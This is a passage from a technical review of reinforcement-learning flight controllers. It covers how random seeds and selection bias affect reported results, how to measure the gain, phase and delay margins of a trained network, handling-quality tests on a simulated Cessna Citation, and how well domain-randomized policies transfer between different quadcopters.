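Later flight results are more encouraging. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 end-to-end policies, each for a simulated quadcopter with different dynamics, and all of them converged. They call this surprising and attribute it to large networks, a reward tuned for reliable training, and SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience and that they find steadier than PPO.

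All 1,000 runs varied the plant but used the same initial seed. That is arguably a harder test than varying the seed, but it leaves open how often training would fail with another seed. The measure of convergence was episode length, which shows how long a drone stays within bounds. As Eschmann and colleagues acknowledge, it does not capture steady-state performance well. For example, a drone that circled its target until time ran out would get the maximum score.

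PPO can be consistent as well. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) trained three quadcopter policies with different reward settings, using five seeds for each, and found little variation in reward. Five runs are not many, however. A recipe that failed 45% of the time would still produce five good runs in a row about one time in twenty.

### Seeds, starting states and repeat tests

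Two studies from autumn 2026 compared the effect of the seed with other sources of variation. Both trained networks by imitation, one to bow a simulated violin string and the other to move a physical robot arm. Neither concerns a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning.

Beigi and Conneely scored networks by the percentage of control steps in which the string vibrated as it does in a proper tone. They trained a network with five seeds and tested each from the same ten starting states. The averages for the five seeds had a spread of 1.3 points, against 19.4 points for the ten starting states. Beigi and Conneely warn that the 1.3-point figure applies only to averages over ten starts. With twenty seeds and averages over three starts, the same architecture typically had a standard deviation of 10.3 points. Networks trained with different seeds do well from different starting states,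 and averaging hides these differences, although a region of attraction depends on them.

The seeds differed more dramatically with Beigi and Conneely's simplified recurrent network, which has an internal memory. When they briefly overrode the bow speed in mid-stroke on the E string, eight of the twenty seeds got stuck, producing a proper tone in less than 9% of the remaining steps. Resetting the memory at every step freed all eight. All twenty seeds used the same training recipe, so nobody could have predicted from it which ones would get stuck.

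A difference between seeds means little unless it exceeds the difference between two tests of the same network. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured both on a low-cost arm that had to put a ball in a basket. Cowling ran each of twelve ten-attempt tests twice, with the same network and object placements both times. The number of successes changed by two on average. Of the 120 placements, 40 had a different outcome the second time, close to the 44 expected if every attempt were an independent draw.

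Two of the four policy types, ACT and π0.5, showed no clear differences between seeds beyond this noise. SmolVLA's seeds did differ in some cases. After training on 200 demonstrations, the policies from its four seeds failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of ten attempts. With Diffusion Policy and 100 demonstrations, one seed succeeded in six of ten attempts and the other twice failed all ten. Ten attempts leave an uncertainty of about 25 percentage points either way, so Cowling concludes only that any seed effect in ACT and π0.5 is small compared with that uncertainty.

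### Equal scores, different loops

The return is a single number, and very different loops can share it. The scalar plant x(next) = 1.2x + u, with a cost of 0.01x² + u² per step and γ = 0.99, makes this easy to see. A policy u = −Kx has a total cost of

(0.01 + K²) / (1 − 0.99(1.2 − K)²) · x².

Suppose two training runs stop before reaching the best gain, K = 0.376, one at K = 0.25 and the other at K = 0.716. Both have the same loss, 0.68x², so they look the same in the training log. But the error shrinks by 5% per step in the low-gain loop and by 52% in the high-gain one. The low-gain loop stops converging once the actuator has lost 20% of its strength, and the high-gain loop once it has lost 72%.

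In *A Few Lessons Learned in Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021) trained networks to control a simulated drone's rotation rates, using 240 combinations of algorithm, network size and inputs. They scored the drone's response by rise time, overshoot and remaining offset. Almost none of the networks with a single hidden layer worked. The best networks from each algorithm reached their targets in time about equally often, but differed much more in overshoot.

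| Algorithm | Targets reached in time | Overshoot within limit | Worst overshoot in a flight, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 99% | 98% | 4% |
| SAC | 97% | 97% | 6% |
| PPO | 97% | 92% | 12% |
| TD3 | 97% | 88% | 20% |

The last column is relative to the size of the commanded change. Each combination has only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to the seed.

Several navigation studies used verifiers, programs that check a network's response over a whole set of inputs, to compare policies with similar scores. In *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (2021), policies trained from three seeds had similar returns, but their violation rates on one safety property were 9.3%, 5.3% and zero. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) used five seeds per task and also found that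 policies with similar success rates differed greatly in safety. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined five policies that differed only in their seed. Each succeeded about 95% of the time and had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier found that every one would steer into a wall on some inputs. Those inputs may never occur in practice, so a violation does not necessarily mean that the policy would crash.

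Most of these checks concern safety, but a few get closer to stability. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) tested 260 policies per algorithm for collisions and for endless loops, such as turning in circles. It found many policies with these flaws and confirmed the findings on a physical robot. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) searched for persistent motions with a high penalty. In one kind, the controller keeps a pole balanced, but the cart beneath it never comes to rest. Because these motions are themselves stable, a system that starts near one is drawn into it and never settles at the target.

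Few studies seem to measure how stability varies when one flight-control training recipe is repeated with many random seeds. Most published comparisons report only reward, success rate or tracking error, so the spread in stability between runs remains largely unknown. With existing tools, an engineer could measure it by computing eigenvalues at hover, Lyapunov exponents or the tolerated loss of motor strength for each of twenty networks.

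### Picking the best run

Eschmann and colleagues say it is common to train with many seeds and keep the best policy, and Islam and colleagues found code for this purpose in a widely used library. There is nothing wrong with this as engineering, because the drone uses only one set of weights and the failures of the discarded networks do not endanger it.

Using the same flights to choose the best network and to estimate its success rate tends to overstate that rate. Suppose that twenty networks each have a true success rate of 90%, and that an engineer flies each one twenty times. Any given network has a 12% chance of a perfect record, but the chance that at least one of the twenty has one is 93%. The engineer will pick that network and may believe that it never fails, although its true success rate is still 90%. New flights after the selection remove this bias. Scores can change substantially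 on re-testing, as when a Diffusion Policy network that had scored seven out of ten scored two when Cowling tested it again six days later.

New flights with the selected network provide evidence about that network only. One good Neuroflight network out of dozens was enough for a demonstration, but a team that changed the propellers and retrained would have had to search for a good network again. To predict how the next run will turn out, readers need to know how many runs failed, and a paper that presents only its best policy leaves this out.

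Choosing among runs by a score also selects only for what the score measures. When Beigi and Conneely enlarged their networks, training error fell in all sixteen combinations of string and architecture, but average control quality also fell in fourteen. With three seeds per combination, hardly any of the individual changes were statistically significant, but anyone choosing by training error would have picked the largest network every time. In the scalar example, choosing by return would be no better than chance at picking a loop that tolerates a 72% loss of actuator strength over one that tolerates only a 20% loss.

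A formal proof avoids the selection problem because it holds for the chosen network no matter how many others failed. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* therefore uses its verifier to find the safest of several policies that otherwise look equivalent. This works only if at least one candidate passes. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023), all 300 policies trained with ordinary PPO violated the same safety property. The paper tentatively attributes this to training data with too few examples of the relevant situation. If so, more seeds would probably not have helped.

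## Measuring the stability margins of a trained network

Training runs with equal scores can produce loops with very different stability margins, so engineers have to measure the margins separately. Most of the tests they have used on conventional controllers for decades also work on a neural network with little change. However, the results need more careful interpretation because the theory behind the tests assumes a linear loop.

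### Gain, phase and delay

The gain margin is the factor by which every command can grow or shrink before the loop becomes unstable. Engineers usually quote it in decibels, as 20 log₁₀ of the factor, so a doubling is about 6 dB. The delay margin is how much extra delay can be added between measurement and command before the loop becomes unstable.

The phase margin takes a little more explaining. Suppose an engineer cuts a linear loop open and feeds in a sine wave. A wave of the same frequency comes back round, larger or smaller and shifted in time. At the crossover frequency it comes back the same size. The phase margin is the additional lag, in degrees of a cycle, that would make this returning wave sustain itself, so that the closed loop oscillates forever. A delay of τ seconds adds 360·f·τ degrees of lag at f hertz, which gives

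delay margin = phase margin / (360 × crossover frequency).

A phase margin of 45° allows 125 ms of added delay if the crossover is at 1 Hz, but only 12.5 ms at 10 Hz. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) warns that a loop with acceptable gain and phase margins can still have a poor delay margin. It recommends the delay margin for nonlinear loops, where phase is difficult to test, and suggests a minimum of around 10% of the system's rise time.

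The plant x(next) = 1.2x + u shows how the margins can conflict. With u = −Kx and every command multiplied by κ, the loop is stable as long as 1.2 − κK lies between −1 and 1. The three gains from the earlier examples then give these limits:

| Gain K | Commands may shrink to | Commands may grow to | Longest delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 880% | 4 steps |
| 0.376 (optimal for γ = 0.99) | 53% | 585% | 2 steps |
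| 0.716 | 28% | 307% | 1 step |

The loops in the first and last rows have equal loss. The high-gain loop tolerates a weak motor better, and the low-gain loop tolerates a slow computer better, so neither is more robust overall.

The textbook definitions hold only for linear loops, where doubling the amplitude of the sine wave doubles the amplitude of the wave that comes back, so one test covers every amplitude. A network's output may change steeply near hover and level off where the motors reach their limits, so the loop has no single gain or crossover frequency. Engineers can either apply the definitions to a linear approximation near one state, or skip the sine-wave test and look for the point at which the full nonlinear loop fails.

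### Linearising the network at hover

An engineer has to find a loop's equilibrium before linearising it. A trained network rarely outputs exactly the hover command at the target, which is why the policy that Hwangbo and colleagues trained settled 1.3 cm away. The engineer can either move the origin of the coordinates to the true equilibrium or correct the network. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) corrects the network for a two-wheeled balancing robot before proving stability over a whole region of states.

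The next step is to differentiate. For small deviations from equilibrium, the closed loop ẋ = f(x, π(x)) behaves like ẋ = Ax, with

A = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x).

The first term describes the plant, and the second describes the feedback through the network. The software that trains networks already computes derivatives like ∂π/∂x, so this calculation is practical even for large networks.

Each eigenvalue of A has the form α + jω, where α is the rate at which one pattern of motion grows and ω/2π is the frequency at which it oscillates. If every α is negative, a theorem by Lyapunov guarantees that the nonlinear loop is asymptotically stable in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but does not give the size of that neighbourhood.

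A delay changes only the feedback term. Writing A_s for the plant's term and A_π for the network's, the eigenvalues λ of the delayed loop satisfy

det(A_s + A_π·e^(−λτ) − λI) = 0.

The engineer increases τ until one of the solutions acquires a real part of zero. That τ is the delay margin at hover.

Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, applied this procedure to 27 networks for a simulated quadcopter moving in a vertical plane. The networks had one to nine hidden layers, each 50, 100 or 200 units wide, and learned by imitation from 200,000 optimal flights. All 27 were stable at hover. Their slowest motions took between 0.59 and 2.54 seconds to decay to a tenth of their initial size, and their delay margins ranged from 22 to 140 ms.

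The networks with a single hidden layer imitated the optimal commands worst, with errors around 0.03, but had the largest delay margins, at 134 to 140 ms. Among the deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues found no clear relation between the margins and the architecture. Accuracy did not predict the delay margin either. Two networks with almost identical errors, 0.0060 and 0.0059, had delay margins of 24 and 71 ms. The comparison includes only one network of each design, so some of this spread may come from chance in training rather than from the architecture. Izzo and colleagues note that repeated training could change the loop's properties.

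### A margin of 63.8 milliseconds

*Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations* (Li, Öztürk and colleagues, 2019) applies the same method to a network intended for fast flight. The network also learned by imitation, with no reinforcement learning, from optimal trajectories computed in advance by a slow solver. Its delay margin at hover was 63.8 ms.

Li and colleagues then simulated a flight to a target with delays of 0, 18 and 36 ms. The motion became less stable as the delay increased. At 36 ms, little more than half the computed margin of 63.8 ms, the drone could neither follow the optimal path nor hover at the end of it. They regard the computed margin as high but conclude that it mostly describes hovering, whereas they care about stability throughout the flight.

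Both results can be right. The margin guarantees recovery only from states close enough to hover, and the region of attraction may shrink long before a change in the loop reaches the margin. For example, suppose the scalar plant's actuator loses 20% of its strength while controlled by the network whose gain is 0.376 between −1 and 1 and whose output levels off outside that range. The linear margin allows a loss of 47%, and small errors still die out. But from x = 1.8, where the undamaged loop recovers, the next state is now 1.2 × 1.8 − 0.8 × 0.376 = 1.859, and the error keeps growing.

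Something similar probably happened to the quadcopter, which reaches its target at the end of a fast manoeuvre. In the model Li and colleagues used, hovering takes only about a quarter of each throttle's range, so a moderate correction can reach the lower limit, beyond which the linear approximation fails.

Izzo and colleagues also tried to assess a whole manoeuvre, a sideways flight of 4 metres. They expanded the drone's later state as a seventh-order polynomial in small changes to its starting state. From the coefficients, they estimated that the drone would still reach hover if its start differed from the planned one by up to about 0.1 in the model's units. This indicates the size of the neighbourhood, which can't be read from the eigenvalues. The result is a numerical estimate rather than a proof, because it depends on truncating the polynomial at the seventh order and ending the flight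 at one and a half times its optimal duration.

### Raising the gain until the loop fails

Testing the nonlinear loop directly needs no derivatives. Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, describe the procedure for a simulated supersonic airframe steered by tail fins:

1. Multiply the command by a gain k just before the actuator, and raise k until the loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is 20 log₁₀ k.
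2. Remove the gain, insert a delay Δt in the same place, and increase it until the loop becomes unstable.
3. Read the frequency f of the resulting oscillation from the simulated response. The phase margin is 360·f·Δt.

At altitudes of 6, 8 and 10 km, the loop met the usual design criteria of a gain margin above 6 dB and a phase margin above 45°. The last step uses linear theory to convert the result to degrees, so the phase margin is accurate only to the extent that the oscillation resembles a sine wave. The final network sets the four gains of a conventional autopilot, so the controller is not end-to-end. Shin and colleagues had tried training a network to command the fins directly, but found that it learned poorly because the airframe is unstable without control.

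*Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe, 2019) defines stability margins that apply to any controller. The gain margin is the range of κ for which the loop with u = κ·π(o) remains stable, where o is the measurement. The delay margin is the largest d for which the loop remains stable when the controller receives each measurement d seconds late. A binary search over a thousand candidate delays finds the delay margin in about ten experiments. The search assumes that a loop that fails at one delay also fails at every longer one, which is usually true but not guaranteed.

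The test also needs a rule for deciding whether a loop is stable, because each experiment runs for a limited time. For a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm, Turchetta's group called a five-second run stable if the pendulum stayed within 4 degrees of upright, and the arm within 8 degrees of its target, throughout the last second. Some controllers that met this criterion failed in longer simulations.

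Turchetta and colleagues' hardware trials are some of the better evidence that stability margins matter in practice, although the controllers had just four linear gains and no network. Five controllers tuned in simulation for performance alone failed in 80% of trials on the real pendulum. Five others that were also tuned to tolerate a large loss of gain never failed, even with 2 grams added to the pendulum. Tuning for delay margin helped less, with failure rates of 32% on the standard pendulum and 84% with the extra mass. Turchetta and colleagues suggest this was because their estimates of the delay margin were noisier.

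### A Cessna Citation, in simulation

Aircraft designers also test handling qualities, meaning whether the controlled aircraft responds as a pilot would want. In the Delft master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Jansen (2024) applied this test to networks trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) to control the pitch of the university's Cessna Citation II research aircraft. 100 times a second, each network receives the pitch acceleration, the tracking error and the elevator position, and sets how fast the elevator moves. A conventional filter, the reference model, turns the pilot's command into a smooth target for the pitch rate.

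The main measure is the Control Anticipation Parameter, or CAP, which compares the first reaction to a step command with the eventual result:

CAP = q̇₀ / n = q̇₀ / (V·q_ss / g).

Here q̇₀ is the initial pitch acceleration, n the steady load factor in g, V the airspeed and q_ss the steady pitch rate. A low CAP makes an aircraft feel sluggish and a high CAP makes it feel twitchy, and either can lead the pilot to overcorrect and set off oscillations. The US military standard that Jansen used grades handling qualities from Level 1, the best, to Level 3. Level 1 requires a CAP between 0.28 and 3.42 per g per second squared and a damping ratio between 0.35 and 1.3.

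Level 1 allows a wide range of initial accelerations. At 90 metres per second, a command that settles at 1 degree per second produces about 0.16 g, and its initial acceleration can be anywhere from 2.6 to 31 degrees per second squared.

The CAP and damping ratio describe a simple aircraft, so Jansen fitted one to each trained loop. After linearising the aircraft and the network, Jansen computed the loop's gain and phase between 0.1 and 10 radians per second, where pilots are most sensitive, and searched for the closest match of the form

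q / q_cmd = K(s + 1/T)·e^(−τs) / (s² + 2ζωs + ω²).

In this equivalent system, q_cmd is the commanded pitch rate, s the Laplace variable, ζ the damping ratio, ω the natural frequency and τ a delay that represents everything the simple model omits. The CAP is ω²·T·g/V, multiplied by a correction for the actuator's lag. A fit counted as successful only if its errors were too small for pilots to notice.

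Jansen trained two versions of a network 76 times each. One was a baseline, and the other, the smoothed version, added a penalty that discourages the network from responding very differently to similar inputs. A run was successful if the network's average tracking error was at most 5% and its average elevator movement was at most 0.5 degrees per second. 26% of the baseline runs and 53% of the smoothed runs succeeded. These rates depend heavily on the thresholds. Doubling the permitted elevator movement raised the baseline's success rate to 75%, and doubling the permitted error raised the smoothed version's to 79%.

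The successful networks then flew in conditions not covered in training. For comparison, Jansen tuned two linear controllers by hand, one with ten times the tracking gain of the other. The table gives the average tracking errors.

| Condition | Baseline network | Smoothed network | Low-gain linear | High-gain linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal: 2,000 m, 90 m/s | 1.3% | 3.6% | 7.7% | 1.3% |
| 2,000 m, 140 m/s | 10.8% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
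| 5,000 m, 90 m/s | 10.1% | 4.5% | 8.4% | 1.5% |
| 5,000 m, 140 m/s | 16.8% | 4.3% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Nominal, centre of gravity 25 cm aft | 9.5% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| Nominal, centre of gravity 25 cm forward | 11.2% | 4.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Jansen reports Level 1 handling qualities for all four controllers in all six conditions, but notes that the comparison includes only successful fits. A loop that no longer resembled a simple aircraft therefore received no rating, which explains how the baseline network could be rated Level 1 despite errors of 10% or more. The Level 1 result applies only to networks that had passed the training criteria and whose responses a simple model could still match.

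The averages also don't show how much the results differed between training runs. One successful baseline network that Jansen examined separately had errors of only 1.7% to 6.9% in the five off-nominal conditions. A few very bad networks raised the average, although they had all met the same criteria in the nominal condition.

The rating also did not account for sensor noise, because it came from a noise-free linear model. With realistic noise and bias, the baseline network's elevator movement rose from 0.44 to 6.87 degrees per second, which Jansen considers unusable because of wear. The smoothed network's rose only from 0.38 to 0.44, though its tracking error more than doubled, to 8.4%. The smoothed network tracked better than the low-gain linear controller, but the high-gain one tracked better throughout, contrary to Jansen's conclusion that the network tracks better than both. Like the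 baseline network, the high-gain controller moved the elevator far too much once there was noise. A linear gain between the two might have done as well as the smoothed network.

All of this took place in simulation, with a model that other researchers had validated against the real aircraft. The thesis leaves both flight tests and the gain and phase margins to future work.

### Many conditions, many networks

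An eigenvalue, a delay margin or a CAP describes small motions near one flight condition for one set of weights. The calculation takes little computation, so it can be repeated many times. Jansen linearised the controller after each of 200 training episodes in every run, about 30,000 times in all. An engineer could do the same for a grid of speeds, loads and battery levels, and for twenty seeds. This would still leave the states between grid points unchecked, and would not show whether the drone recovers from a large disturbance at any grid point.

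Changing one quantity at a time can also mislead, because a real machine seldom changes in just one respect. In the scalar example with K = 0.716, the system stays stable with commands up to 307% of their nominal size if they arrive on time, but only up to 140% if they arrive one step late. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that gain and delay margins may not fully characterise robustness.

Recent work has moved towards building tolerance into the control system. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains a controller together with a certificate of its robustness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) instead trains the policy on a plant without delay, then adds a Smith predictor, a classical device that uses a model of the plant to compensate for a known delay. The paper states conditions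 under which the loop tolerates errors in that model, but only for a fixed linear controller.

Every margin computed from a model also depends on what the model leaves out. The quadcopter that Izzo and colleagues simulated reaches any commanded pitch rate instantly. Real motors need time to change speed, and that lag alone could use up much of a 22 ms margin. The sensors and the computer add further delay.

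## Flying one network on different hardware

When an engineer fits new motors to a drone, the network's weights stay the same but the closed loop changes, so the stability margins measured with the old motors may no longer hold.

### Why a design change is hard to reason about

*Learning to Fly in Seconds* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2024) lists the physical parameters that matter at each level of quadcopter control. Commands closer to the motors depend on more parameters, including all those that matter at the levels above.

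| The controller commands | Parameter that starts to matter |
|---|---|
| Total thrust and rotation rates | Mass |
| Total thrust and torques | Inertia |
| The thrust of each rotor | Frame geometry |
| The speed of each rotor | Thrust and torque curves of the propellers |
| Speed set-points for the motors | Motor lag |
| Motor power | Battery level |

An end-to-end policy works near the bottom of this table, so almost any change to the drone affects it.

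In a cascade, each of these parameters belongs to a specific part of the controller. New motors change the thrust curve and the lag, so the engineer corrects the mixer and rechecks the rate loop. *Learning a Single Near-hover Position Controller for Vastly Different Quadcopters* (2022) notes that replacing the motors means repeating both the parameter estimation and the tuning. But the engineer can calculate the effect of the change in advance. In an end-to-end network, the old motor's characteristics are implicit in all the weights, so there is no single value to correct.

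For *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede and colleagues measured the parameters of two racing quadcopters, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers, and found large differences. The small drone can lift about 5.8 times its weight and the large one about 11 times. In their model, the throttle setting at which the small drone hovers would give the large one about 1.7 times the thrust it needs to hover.

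The two drones also respond differently to small corrections. With each drone at its own hover throttle, the same small change in throttle accelerates the large drone 1.4 times as much vertically, pitches it 1.9 times as hard and rolls it 0.9 times as hard. A factor of 1.9 is 5.6 dB, which would use up nearly all of a 6 dB gain margin. Scaling the network's output by a single factor could not correct all three differences. A conventional mixer has separate coefficients for thrust, roll and pitch, so an engineer would change each one.

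### The Delft experiment

Ferede and colleagues trained nine networks for 100 million steps each, all with three layers of 64 units. Four were specialists for the 3-inch drone, trained on its measured model with every parameter varied by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30%. Four more were specialists for the 5-inch drone. The ninth, the general network, trained on wide parameter ranges intended to include both drones.

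The task was to race around a figure-eight track with seven gates, each 1.5 metres across. Every network flew 1,000 simulated rollouts of up to 12 seconds on each drone. A rollout counted as a crash if the drone hit the ground or left a 10 by 10 by 7 metre box.

| Network | Crashes, 3-inch drone | Crashes, 5-inch drone | Gates passed, 3-inch | Gates passed, 5-inch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5.4% | 1.2% | 40 | 52 |
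| 3-inch, 30% variation | 0.0% | 99.8% | 41 | 4 |
| 3-inch, 20% | 0.0% | 100% | 43 | 3 |
| 3-inch, 10% | 0.3% | 100% | 46 | 2 |
| 3-inch, none | 0.6% | 100% | 46 | 2 |
| 5-inch, 30% variation | 100% | 0.1% | 3 | 49 |
| 5-inch, 20% | 100% | 0.3% | 1 | 58 |
| 5-inch, 10% | 100% | 1.5% | 4 | 55 |
| 5-inch, none | 100% | 2.0% | 1 | 59 |

On the wrong drone, the specialists lasted between 0.7 and 2.2 seconds on average. Varying the parameters by 30% in training barely helped.

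The group then flew each specialist on its own drone, and the general network on both. They made three 12-second flights with each combination, the first with a full battery and the last with a nearly empty one. They also repeated every flight in the simulator from the same starting state. The table gives the number of gates passed.

| Network | 3-inch, real | 3-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated |
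|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 31 | 42 | 46 | 53 |
| Specialist, 30% variation | 37 | 41 | 41–42 | 48 |
| Specialist, 20% | 35–36 | 43 | 48–49 | 58 |
| Specialist, 10% | 38–39 | 46 | 46–47 | 58 |
| Specialist, none | 5–7 | 46 | 8–13 | 59–60 |

The specialists trained without variation were among the best in simulation but failed in reality, a difference known as the simulation-to-reality gap. A network faces unfamiliar hardware even on the drone it trained for, because the real drone never quite matches the model. On the 3-inch drone, the total reward dropped from simulation to reality by about 7 points for the specialist trained with 30% variation, 18 points with 10% and 73 points with none.

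More variation does not always narrow the gap. The general network had by far the widest training ranges but lost 20 points on the 3-inch drone, more than the specialist trained with 10% variation. How much speed it lost also depended on the drone. On the small drone it passed fewer gates than any working specialist, while on the large one it did about as well as the specialist trained with 10% variation.

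Each row describes a single trained network, so some of the differences between neighbouring rows may come from the random seed. The gate count also doesn't distinguish an unstable control loop from a stable one that flies a slightly wrong path. The specialists without variation kept flying at an average of 6.5 to 7.5 metres per second while missing the gates, which could happen in either case.

### Domain randomization as an algorithm

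The technique behind these results, domain randomization, changes ordinary training in only one respect:

1. Choose a range for each physical parameter. Together the parameters form a list ξ.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a new ξ from the ranges and simulate a drone with those values.
3. Fly that drone with the current policy, without revealing ξ to it.
4. Update the weights to raise the return averaged over all the drones.

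In symbols, training now looks for the weights θ that maximise

E_ξ[ J(θ, ξ) ],

where J(θ, ξ) is the expected return on the drone with parameters ξ.

This kind of robustness reduces speed. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann and colleagues explain that a policy without memory cannot identify which drone it is flying. It therefore has to act cautiously in any state that would be critical for a weak drone, even when the drone it is flying could do better.

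A level turn gives a rough idea of how much hardware variation slows a drone. A drone that can lift T times its weight can accelerate sideways at g·√(T² − 1) without losing height, and its top speed through a given bend is proportional to the square root of that acceleration. With 30% variation, the weakest version of the 3-inch drone has T = 4.1 instead of 5.8, so it must take the bend 17% more slowly. In the Delft simulations, the average speed of the 3-inch specialist dropped by 22%, from 8.8 to 6.9 metres per second, when the variation rose from none to 30%.

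In the Delft reward, a drone that crashes loses 10 points plus the progress reward it would have earned over the rest of the flight. Because training maximizes the average reward, it can produce a policy that crashes a few weak drones if that policy flies the others fast enough to make up for the lost points.

For linear plants with an undiscounted quadratic cost, a controller with a finite average cost must stabilise every plant in the sample, because a single unstable plant makes the average infinite. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) proves that its training algorithm preserves stability and lowers the average cost at every step, but leaves nonlinear systems to future work.

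Optimising average performance may also be the wrong aim when the designer knows little about the new hardware. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares domain randomization with robust control, which designs for every plant in an uncertainty set. As data accumulate, domain randomization with a suitable sampling distribution approaches the optimal cost as fast as any method can. With little data, robust control does better because it can stabilise a plant from coarse parameter estimates. A team that has just fitted an unfamiliar motor has little data.

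A fixed controller can also handle only so much variation in hardware. Take the plant x(next) = 1.2x + bu, where b is the strength of the actuator. With u = −Kx, the loop is stable for b between 0.2/K and 2.2/K, so whatever the gain K, the strongest actuator must be less than 11 times as strong as the weakest. For a plant whose error doubles at each step without control, the limit is a factor of three. More training would not raise these limits, but a policy that adapts while running could.

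### Covering the new drone

Ferede and colleagues attribute the crashes on the wrong drone to parameter ranges that do not overlap. Training for the 3-inch drone with 30% variation raised its thrust coefficient from 14.3 to at most 18.6, but the 5-inch drone's is 27.1. The largest pitch coefficient in that training was 364, and the smallest on the 5-inch drone is 548. One pitch coefficient would have to more than triple to get from the small drone's value to the large one's. Variation of about 70% around the large drone's values would have included the small drone's.

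For the general network, the group set the ranges directly instead of as percentages. Even these ranges do not quite include the 3-inch drone. Its four roll coefficients, one per motor, run from 479 to 650, but the training drones had all four within 50 of a common value, so none was as lopsided as the real one. Comparing each coefficient separately with the overall range of 200 to 800 would not have revealed this mismatch. It may be part of why the general network crashed more often on the 3-inch drone, though the drone's lower thrust could also explain the crashes.

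A network can keep a drone under control outside the ranges it was trained on. During the fastest lap in Abu Dhabi, Bahnam and colleagues measured forces, moments and motor speeds that at times differed from the nominal model by more than 30%, and the drone stayed under control. The RAPTOR network, trained on drones that could lift at most five times their weight, also flew a simulated drone that could lift twelve times its weight. That drone had a large height error, which disappeared when Eschmann and colleagues capped its thrust at five times its weight. Outside their training ranges, networks sometimes degrade gradually and sometimes fail within a second, and these experiments provide no rule for predicting which will happen.

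Small differences also matter, because drones of the same model are not identical. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites variation between drones as one reason for randomizing thrust, drag and inertia by 10% and mass by 5%. It also adds a random delay of up to 40 milliseconds.

### Telling the network what it is flying

Ferede and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of giving the network the drone's parameters as inputs, testing both true and noisy values. They also tried adding the last one to three actions or states, from which a network might infer the parameters. None of these changes clearly improved performance over 1,000 rollouts, so the group left them out. They call the result unexpected and suggest that longer training or a different representation of the parameters might help.

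Later work supports the suggestion about representation. In *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*, Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026) trained single networks to fly randomly generated six-rotor drones, many of them asymmetric or with tilted motors. Their main network receives a matrix that describes how much each motor accelerates and turns the drone, already scaled by mass and inertia. It flew 85% of 1,024 test designs around a course without crashing. The figure was 67% when mass and inertia were separate inputs, 54% when the network received raw motor positions and angles, and 38% when it received no description of the drone.

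All four versions had a memory, so past observations alone were not enough to identify such varied airframes. Since the raw positions helped less than the scaled matrix, the Delft group's null result may be due to the form of its inputs. But the two experiments differ in several other ways, including the task and the range of designs.

### From three small drones to random airframes

Molchanov, Chen and colleagues had the first well-known success in *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (2019), flying the same end-to-end networks on drones weighing 33, 73 and 124 grams. For each setting, they trained five networks from different random seeds and picked one, partly by eye. The table gives the average error, in metres, on a gentle figure-eight.

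| Controller | 33 g | 73 g | 124 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the 33 g drone's model | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Same, with 20% variation | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Network trained on wide ranges | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Conventional controller, one set of gains | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

The first network, trained without any randomization, flew on a drone almost four times as heavy as the one it was trained for, whereas every Delft specialist crashed on the wrong drone. The difference probably comes from the dynamics each control loop had to handle. The two lighter drones have almost the same thrust-to-weight ratio, 1.9 and 2.0. For the heaviest, Molchanov and colleagues capped the motor speed at 60% of its maximum to compensate for its higher ratio, so they did use one known parameter. Their drones also flew at no more than 1.6 metres per second, while the Delft drones raced at up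 to 12 or 13.

The conventional controller tracked the path at least as well as the networks with one set of gains, although its gravity compensation was still tuned for each drone. But it oscillated at 5 to 6 Hz on the lightest and heaviest drones, while the networks showed no significant oscillation. This is one of the few cross-platform comparisons to measure anything close to stability.

Later studies with small Crazyflie drones show that randomization is not always necessary. In *Learning to Fly in Seconds*, Eschmann and colleagues transferred a network to a real drone without randomizing the drone's parameters in training. They carefully modelled the motor lag, gave the network its own past commands, and trained with sensor noise and random forces. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) compared several amounts of randomization, with five seeds for each. In a six-second hover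 test, a conventional PID controller held its position best and the best network came second. Randomization probably matters more in racing, where the motors run near their limits and model errors are larger.

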